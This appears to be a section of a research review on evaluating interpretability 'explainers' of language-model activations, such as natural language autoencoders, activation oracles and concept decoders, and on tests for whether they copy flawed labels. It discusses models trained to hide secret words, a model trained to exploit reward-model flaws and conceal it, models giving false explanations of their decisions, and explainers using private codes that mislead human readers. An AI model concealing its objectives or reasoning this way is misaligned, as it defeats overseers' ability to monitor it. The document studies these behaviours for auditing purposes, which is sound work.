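An explainer's answer can also fail to reflect something it has read. In their secret-word experiments, Bersia and Gaintseva trained Activation Oracles on the altered models as well as the original. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

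The oracles that failed to name the word still contained information about it. A linear probe on their activations identified the word far more often than chance, and removing the oracle's trained weight changes from layers 18 to 23 made the correct word more probable again. An explainer can therefore read information from a representation without reporting it, so one that keeps giving an old answer may still have registered the change. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the word, and the study covered only five words and one base model.

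## Explainers trained without an interpretability method's labels

An explainer cannot learn to copy an interpretability method if none of its training labels came from that method. Two recent designs mostly do without such labels. One trains an explainer to write descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation. The other trains an explainer to predict text from a short list of concepts it detects in the activations.

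### How natural language autoencoders work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes the first design. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The explainer, called the verbalizer, receives one activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only $z$ and outputs $\hat h$, its estimate of $h$. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced $h$.

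Training reduces the average squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes an explanation more probable if the reconstructor gets close to $h$ from it. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

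Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs $\bar h$ has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If guessing the average leaves a squared error of 100 and the reconstructor leaves 30, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't specify what $z$ should contain. Suppose $h$ is the activation at "Tokyo" in "flights from Tokyo to Paris", and the direction $v$ responds only to financial centres. "A financial centre" may give a better reconstruction than "a city", so the objective no longer rewards a habit of choosing broad categories. But "a passage about flights from Tokyo" could give a better reconstruction than either, even though it doesn't describe what $v$ responds to.

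### What the initial training leaves behind

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Supervised training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

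These explainers start from labels, but no interpretability method produced them. Opus wrote the lists from the text alone, guessing what a model might be processing. The verbalizer learns their style of short paragraphs with bold headings and keeps it throughout later training, which penalizes moving too far from the initial verbalizer. Without the initial stage, some early runs began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

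The labels seem to affect content as well as style. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which the initial training used deliberately implausible descriptions. Reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap in reconstruction, with the resulting autoencoder reaching an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard version.

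### True themes and false details

Anthropic's larger autoencoders produce fewer false claims, but they still produce many. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that did not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims that it could check against the input text. About 64% of the claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning, while the quality of the writing declined.

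They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that one would expect this order if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right region of activation space. A true claim about the text is usually closest, but a false claim on a neighbouring subject is still close enough to help somewhat.

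Repetition is a somewhat better guide, since claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. However, these measurements cover only claims about the input, because nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" against the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured informativeness with five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain. On all three Claude models they studied, scores rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tests. The tests can therefore compare autoencoders, but they can't show that an explanation contains anything beyond the text.

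### Changing a rhyme by editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations are causally linked to the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor $R$. They then added the difference to the activation at the line break:

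$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent.

The result shows that the reconstructor turns these words into directions that affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right. The researchers supplied the word "mouse" and could have inserted it just as easily into an explanation that wrongly described the model's plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

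They addressed this in a second experiment, where the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Opus more likely to give an odd number, although the edit didn't name an answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the model may have responded to the added vector as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers were penalised. If so, the vector carried the content of the edit, and the experiment doesn't show that the model already held the belief stated in the explanation. The behaviour was also fragile and did not appear on Anthropic's public interface.

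Replacing the whole activation is a stricter test than adding a vector to it. Patching in the reconstruction of the "mouse" explanation at the line break did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same patch consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, which was patched at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. An explanation can therefore name a plan at a layer where changing the plan has little effect on the output.

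An auditing experiment gives better evidence that the verbalizer reads its activation. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. It had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data. The verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it might have recalled the documents from its own weights. But verbalizers trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the verbalizer's output also depended on the activation.

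In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each of these models' activations, which removed much of the input text's influence, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models. As with the Activation Oracles on such models, text inversion could not have supplied the word.

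### Predictive Concept Decoders

The second design restricts what the explainer can see. In Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, an encoder first compresses each activation $a$ of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a few active concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores every concept, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives these vectors and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on information useful for many questions.

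Huang and colleagues first train the two parts together on web text. They divide each passage into three segments of 16 tokens, take activations from the middle segment, and train the decoder to predict the last. The target is the passage's real text, which worked slightly better than Llama's own predictions. A decoder can therefore do well by recovering the middle segment and continuing it, as in the Activation Oracles' training on nearby words.

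In a second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. The labels for these questions come from Llama's behaviour, because the dataset includes only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions imply the same assumption. On gender and age, which were left out of this training, the decoder eventually matched an explainer that received the full activations.

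The decoder also did well on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, half of the decoder's answers showed awareness of the harmful action. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%. But on another kind of jailbreak, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's score.

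In another test, Llama had to name a large prime number, and the prompt gave the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often than Llama did when asked. However, the activations came from the message containing the shortcut, which Llama needed to name the prime, so text inversion would have been enough to reveal it.

It cannot explain another result. Huang and colleagues added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." The decoder had never trained on altered activations, but it named the concept far more often than either Llama itself or an explainer trained without the concept list.

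Researchers can also inspect the concepts behind a surprising answer. Llama often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates, so an intervention supports the explanation.

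The evidence is weaker for refusals of harmful requests. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept linked to legal contexts was highly active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also covers full stops and references to future events. No intervention tested whether this concept affected the refusals.

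### What reconstruction can reward

For a fixed target model, the input text determines the activation. The reconstructor starts with the layers that computed the activation, so a verbalizer could score well by quoting the input (text inversion). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quoting but not wholesale copying. For long inputs, the length limit prevents wholesale copying.

A short quotation from the input can still be enough to reconstruct much of an activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions reached about 0.8. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard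 version. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Claude, but they show that a reconstructor can reach an FVE above 0.6 without any description of the model's processing.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested explanations by replacing single claims with false alternatives. For a released autoencoder based on Qwen2.5-7B, this noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because similar tests often missed topics known to be in the activation. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the explanation's general subject.

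Denamganaï proves a more general limit. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the relabelling and the reconstructor reverses it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

and the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although a human reader now reads "mouse" where the verbalizer means "rabbit". Such private codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on small synthetic tasks. They seem to be a smaller problem in Anthropic's Claude autoencoders, where paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

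Even without a code, explanations may be too vague to separate a true account from a false one. Denamganaï had a language model judge choose between an accurate description of a conversation and versions with one or two altered claims. The score was the judge's improvement over a baseline that used mismatched evidence, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when it was given the explanations, and 92% to 100% when it was given the transcripts.

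### Causes that the explanations leave out

A reader can answer those questions from the transcript, but often can't tell from it whether a hint or an opinion changed the model's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked Qwen and Gemma models survey questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a statement that most people chose option C. Sood then used a simple word-based classifier to recover three facts from the explanations. Its AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was at least 0.98 for the model's answer, at least 0.81 for the direction of the pressure where Sood could measure it, and only 0.58 to 0.60 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

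Linear probes on the same activations did better than the word-based classifier, so the verbalizers probably left out information that was available to them, although such a classifier could miss a point that an explanation makes indirectly. Sood also added a sentence to explanations stating that the user's opinion had influenced the model. The reconstruction was no better when the sentence was true than when it was false, which suggests that training did not reward the verbalizer for reporting this influence. Denamganaï found a similar gap with hints in multiple-choice questions. A probe could detect the hint's causal role, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

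Bazzani and Mossing also consider the possibility that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. They cite the CHIVE result that interpretability tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits. In their own hint test, neither longer training nor richer inputs improved the explanations. The probe results make it unlikely that the information is always missing, though it may be weak.

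Their explanations did reveal some things that Qwen could not report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from the explanations than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the clues were in the text. The verbalizer might have learned to notice them from the descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for its initial training.

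After the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, further training kept improving reconstruction but made explanations worse at identifying a book's historical period and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction displaced information useful to a reader. Training without the method's labels no longer rewards an explainer for copying the method's errors, but it does reward whatever explanation best identifies the activation or predicts the next words, and a good description of the text can do both.

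## Testing explainers where the method is wrong

An explainer that copies an interpretability method should differ from one that tracks the target model's mechanism only on the questions the method gets wrong (the disagreement set).

### Measuring copying on disputed questions

Suppose researchers hold out 10,000 questions and the method's labels are wrong for 5% of them. One explainer copies the method perfectly and another tracks the mechanism perfectly:

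| | Agreement with the labels, all questions | Correct answers, all questions | Correct answers, 500 disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copier | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Perfect tracker | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The usual score is agreement with the labels, which ranks the copier five points higher.

Real explainers also make mistakes of their own, and these can hide the difference. Let $d$ be the share of questions that are disputed and $a$ the share of the undisputed ones that the explainer answers correctly. Let $c$ be the share of disputed questions on which it gives the method's wrong answer. Then

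$$\text{agreement with the labels} = (1-d)\,a + d\,c$$

With $d$ at 5%, raising $c$ from 0% to 100% increases agreement with the labels by only five percentage points. An explainer with $a = 90\%$ and $c = 100\%$ agrees with the labels on 90.5% of questions. One with $a = 94\%$ and $c = 10\%$ agrees on 89.8%, so it ranks lower. But if it answers the other 90% of disputed questions correctly, it is right on 93.8% of all questions, compared with 85.5% for the first explainer.

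The number to report is therefore $c$. If there are $n$ disputed questions, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(c) = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is at most about 4 points either way, and with 50 it can reach 14. These figures assume the questions are independent, which they often won't be, because a method tends to fail in the same way on similar cases. If the 500 questions fall into 20 groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same group, they provide about as much information as 86 independent questions, and the margin can reach about 11 points.

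A low $c$ does not by itself show tracking, since an explainer that outputs nonsense has a $c$ of zero. Researchers should also report how often the explainer gives the correct answer and how often it gives neither that answer nor the method's.

A high $c$ can also be misleading. Suppose the direction $v$ responds only to financial centres but its label is "city names". An explainer that decodes $v$ into "Tokyo" and "Paris" and summarises them will also answer "city names", even if it has learned nothing about how the method tends to label directions. The best disputed questions are therefore those where an input-only baseline gives an answer that differs from both the method's answer and the correct one.

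Researchers also have to choose the questions without looking at the explainer's answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 answers that had scored zero, so their sample doesn't meet this requirement. It leaves out the cases where the explainer repeated a wrong label.

### Where feature descriptions fail

The best-documented failures are in automatic feature descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 had simulator scores of at least 0.8, so they were among the best available.

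For each description, a language model wrote sentences containing words that fit it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the text that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, descriptions with higher simulator scores were not more accurate. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 had written its descriptions from much stronger activations.

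Huang and colleagues also estimate how rarely the simulator score reveals that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. Sampling passages that match the description would quickly expose the error.

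Their other test was causal. They grouped neurons whose descriptions mentioned the same concept, such as locations, and chose a task that depends on it, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from a prompt about another country and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by measuring which ones were active on numbers.

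This result counts against using the descriptions to find what causes an answer. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are false, because the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A neuron can respond to place names even if changing it alone has little effect on the answer.

Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and randomised networks, which is a failure of the scoring rather than of the descriptions. Scores were near chance only when they replaced the vector for each input token with fresh noise. Yet features in the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider range of tokens, while those in randomised networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A description such as "the word 'bank'" may therefore be true of a feature in a randomised network.

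### Where interventions mislead

With patching and ablation, the errors lie in what researchers infer from the results. A clear case comes from patching a single direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that has three hidden numbers and simply returns its input $x$:

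$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The number $h_1$ has no effect on the output, $h_2$ is always zero, and $h_3$ carries the signal. Suppose a run with input 3 is patched from a run with input 7, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden numbers change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 7. The patch works by using the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, a pathway that the unpatched network never uses, but the result makes the direction appear to carry the input.

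They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and then describes John giving something to someone, so the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer (a layer that processes each token separately) so that patching along it would change the answer. This patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5% of the preference.

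Researchers disagree about whether this is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that in the toy network, the distinction between used and unused directions depends on the choice of axes. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that other researchers dispute the interpretation of the GPT-2 result. They avoid the question by comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training. Across six small models, patching the learned direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

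In one film review, patching the whole activation at a verb moved the model's verdict 9% as far as swapping the entire review did. Patching the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which rewarded a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, the excess largely disappeared.

Li and colleagues patched whole activations, so this problem doesn't affect their labels, but it would affect an explainer trained to report which directions carry a concept.

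Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it was recalling facts. When they removed an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a middle layer that adds 10 to the answer's score may lower the final score by only about 3.

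Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on after an ablation. They varied the signal from an important neuron gradually, with $\lambda = 1$ for its normal value and $\lambda = -1$ for its value on a statement with the opposite truth value. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the model's verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

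The researchers tested 81 later components in four models. Of these, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope already counteracts the neuron in the intact model, and ablating the neuron removes what the component was counteracting. The researchers had selected components linked to words for true and false, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. The result also implies that setting a component to zero and setting it to its average, two standard ablations, can give different results because they correspond to different values of $\lambda$.

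The wording of questions in a disagreement set matters because a layer can contribute substantially to an output that would barely change without it. An explainer trained on ablation results has copied an error only if it is asked how much the layer contributes and answers with how little the output would change if the layer were removed.

### Training on a cheap approximation

Researchers can build a disagreement set from a method that approximates a more expensive one. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient instead of running the patch. If $m(h)$ is the output as a function of the activation and $h'$ is the replacement, the full effect and the estimate are

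$$\Delta = m(h') - m(h), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla m(h)\cdot(h' - h)$$

The two differ when the output is not linear between $h$ and $h'$. For example, let $m(h)$ be zero until $h$ reaches 5 and then rise by 1 for each further unit of $h$. Moving $h$ from 4 to 9 raises the output by 4, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

Researchers could train an explainer only on the estimates, run the full patch on the test questions, and score the explainer on the questions where the estimate and the full patch disagree. The correct answers would come from measurement, so no language model would have to judge the explainer. A second explainer, trained on full patching results, would show how many of these questions an explainer can answer correctly. If the first explainer gave the full-patching answer nearly as often as the second, it would have corrected for the errors in its training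 labels. This test is a proposal, since Li and colleagues trained on full patching results from the start.

The approximation's errors are probably regular enough for an explainer to copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz used gradients to estimate the largest effect any single direction could have at a site. At 4,894 of their sites, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the estimate, mostly because the patch changed the model's attention pattern. An explainer could learn to recognise these sites from the layer and token position.

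### Planting errors in the labels

Researchers can add errors to the training labels deliberately instead of searching for existing ones. They would give the same kind of wrong label to every training question in a recognisable group, then ask the explainer about new questions from that group. In the patching task, they could label the output as unchanged whenever the swapped-in vector comes from a sentence about Italy. Neither the text nor world knowledge suggests this answer, so an explainer that gives it must have learned it from the labels.

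Researchers could plant 10, 100 and 1,000 false labels and measure $c$ each time to find out how many the explainer needs to reach a high $c$. This would be more informative than changing every label in the group, because the loss rewards the wrong answer and any flexible explainer should eventually learn it. An explainer that relies on the target's computation should learn a false label more slowly than an equally arbitrary but harmless one, such as an extra word at the end of every answer about Italy, while an explainer that only predicts labels should learn both at about the same rate.

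The explainer also has to be able to detect the group. Layer number is an uncertain choice for feature descriptions, because removing it from the prompt barely changed the descriptions Li and colleagues obtained. However, their explainer might start using the number if the labels depended on it.

Two groups have run similar tests on trained explainers. Pepper and colleagues converted their labels to capitals, and the adapter copied the capitals. This tested whether the adapter copies style, but not whether it copies errors. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on labels that were true of Llama, and Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than those labels. This is evidence against copying when the questions are about behaviour, which a model can answer by working out its own response. A test for feature descriptions, where the model has no such shortcut, is still only a proposal.

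### Training on one method and testing on another

If an explainer has learned what its vectors represent, it should also do well by the standards of a method it never trained on. Pepper and colleagues have come closest to testing this, by trying the Wikipedia adapter on SAE features. The adapter beat the untrained model on hit rate but did worse on detection scoring.

In the other direction, an adapter trained on Llama Scope feature labels was tested on identifying Wikipedia topics. A search system using its descriptions ranked the right topic first in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% without training and 79.4% for the same kind of adapter trained on topics. So some of what the adapters learn carries over between methods, but much does not.

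The full-matrix adapter had the best score on held-out topics but the worst transfer. After it was trained on topics, its descriptions of Llama Scope features had a hit rate of 22%, below the untrained model's roughly 30%. Its held-out score therefore did not predict its failure on another method's vectors.

When two methods disagree, researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. Suppose the training method is wrong on 5% of 10,000 questions, the second method is wrong on 8%, and their errors are independent. Excluding the 40 questions where both are wrong, they disagree on 1,220, and the training method is right on 760 of those. A perfect tracker would therefore give the training method's answer on 62% of the disagreements, while a copier would give it on all of them. The test can still distinguish the two if researchers compare $c$ with 62% rather than zero.

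The two methods should also fail for different reasons. A good pairing is training on descriptions of what activates a feature and testing with intervention scoring, which measures the feature's effect on the model's output.

### Controls

A disagreement set shows whose answer the explainer gives. Controls help to show where the answer came from.

| Control | What it would mean if the explainer still scored well | Status for trained explainers |
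|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels between training questions | The score rewards typical labels, whatever the question | Proposal |
| Randomise the target model's weights | The score does not depend on what the target learned | Proposal; Heap and colleagues applied it to a labelling method |
| Swap in activations from another input | The explainer relies on the rest of the prompt | Jakkli and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues ran related tests |
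| Insert a vector of zeros | A generic answer is enough | Pepper and colleagues ran it |

An explainer trained on shuffled labels can learn how labels look and which are common, but not which label belongs to which question. Its score against the real labels is a baseline for style alone. That baseline could be strong if the score is the training loss, because most of the reduction in loss that Pepper and colleagues achieved came from adding a vector that was the same for every feature.

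Hewitt and Liang introduced a stricter version for linear probes in 2019. They gave each word one random label and used the same label in training and testing, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. Subtracting a method's score on such arbitrary labels from its score on the real ones can change which method looks best. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts in a model, learned directions typically score two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that after this subtraction, learned directions typically scored higher at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

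Randomising weights is an older check from image classification. As Makelov and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels gave similar results whether or not the classifier had been trained. If a trained explainer scores as well on a target model with randomised weights as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that it has read anything the target learned. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the randomised model's vectors may just be unlike those the explainer can read.

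Suppose an explainer receives an activation from layer 15 and predicts the result of patching it. If researchers randomise only layers 20 to 32 of the target model, the correct answer may change, but the explainer's input stays the same, so its answer must too. If the explainer is a separate model, its only information about those later layers comes from its own weights, which may contain a copy of the layers or a summary of past labels.

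Swapping activations tests whether the explainer uses the vector at all. In the patching task, researchers could keep the prompt about Paris and replace the vector from "Rome" with one from "Madrid". An explainer that uses the vector should then change "Italy" to "Spain" where the patch succeeds. This tests whether the explainer relies on the vector more directly than the experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a new explainer without the vector. But an explainer that only recovers the word "Madrid" from the vector would also pass, so the swap does not rule out text inversion.

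The zero vector is most useful on the disputed questions. If an explainer answers "city names" both for $v$ and for a vector of zeros, its error is a default answer learned from the labels. If it gives the wrong answer only for $v$, it is using information from the vector and may have inferred "city names" from the words it decoded. Since zeros are unlike anything in training, researchers should repeat the test with the average training vector.

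## Testing explainers on models whose mechanism is known

A test on disputed questions needs correct answers. For naturally trained models, these usually come from a second interpretability method, which has errors of its own. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the target model to a specification of what it will do, or even how it will do it, and using that specification as the source of correct answers.

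### Building a model with a known answer

A compiler gives the most complete specification of a model's mechanism. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. For example, a program that counts how often each letter occurs turns "b a b" into 2, 1, 2. The program compares each letter with all the letters in the input, including itself, and counts the matches. The compiler builds an attention head and an MLP layer to do this. The transformer isn't trained, so the designer knows what every weight is for.

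Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has a separate place in the activations. Tracr's developers also think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to implement known circuits, such as those Tracr produces. The training procedure patches a network's activations and penalises any difference between the effect of each patch and the effect of the matching change in the circuit. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary network, but the designer still knows which part does what. However, each network performs only one task, while a language model performs many.

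Researchers can also fine-tune an ordinary language model on a hidden rule. This is the most realistic option, but also the one where researchers know the least about the mechanism. They know which inputs should change the output, but not how the weights produce the change. A model that learned to approve cheap cars might compare each price with a threshold, or it might have memorised which prices count as cheap.

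### What interpretability tools reveal about a hidden rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools on models fine-tuned to follow hidden rules. The 720 models, all fine-tuned from Gemma-2-2B, make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or safety policies. Each input has ten named fields, such as colour or release year, and each model's rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them.

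A third of the models learned only to make decisions. Another third also learned to give a true explanation, such as "because logging = Off". The rest learned to give a false explanation, which named only fields that the rule ignores.

An agent then had to work out each model's rule from ten of its decisions, with or without the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the remaining 90 inputs. These are the percentages of decisions predicted correctly:

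| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only the gradient and RelP (relevance patching) helped in all three settings. The gradient measures how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each field, and RelP is a more elaborate version of the same idea. The logit lens (which converts activations directly into scores for words), SAE features, and circuit tracing (which maps how features influence one another) made little difference. The margins of error are about two points either way, so RelP's lead over no tool is more certain than the plain gradient's.

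The unhelpful tools may have detected information that the model represented but didn't use in its decision. For the car models, Zhong and colleagues had several tools score each field, then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on whether the field was in the rule. This share was 56% for RelP and 19% for the gradient, but no more than about 2% for the others. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended simply on which field was being scored. It could detect that a model was processing the colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

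This matters when researchers choose a tool to supply labels. An explainer that perfectly copied the logit lens would name much the same fields whatever the rule was. RelP would be a better choice, but the rules that GPT-5.1 wrote with its help had an F1 score of 78, because they still named some wrong fields and missed some right ones. When the designer knows the rule, the rule itself is a better label than any tool's output. The SAE result may understate how well SAEs work in general, because the features came from a public set made for the original Gemma models and may have missed directions that fine-tuning introduced.

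Models trained on false explanations provide more direct evidence on copying, because their labels are always wrong. Each model used the right fields to make its decisions, with over 95% accuracy, but learned to name the wrong ones in the same reply. Having the computation inside the same network did not prevent this. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that explanations follow a model's behaviour when enough of the labels match it. But copying was unusually easy here, since each model had 100,000 training examples and only one false rule to learn.

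Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $G$ is how much the tool's output raises the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$G \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond the information the agent already has. The same bound applies if $W$ is a trained explainer's answer. If the explainer only restates what the agent could infer from the transcript, $I$ is zero and a perfect predictor gains nothing from the answer.

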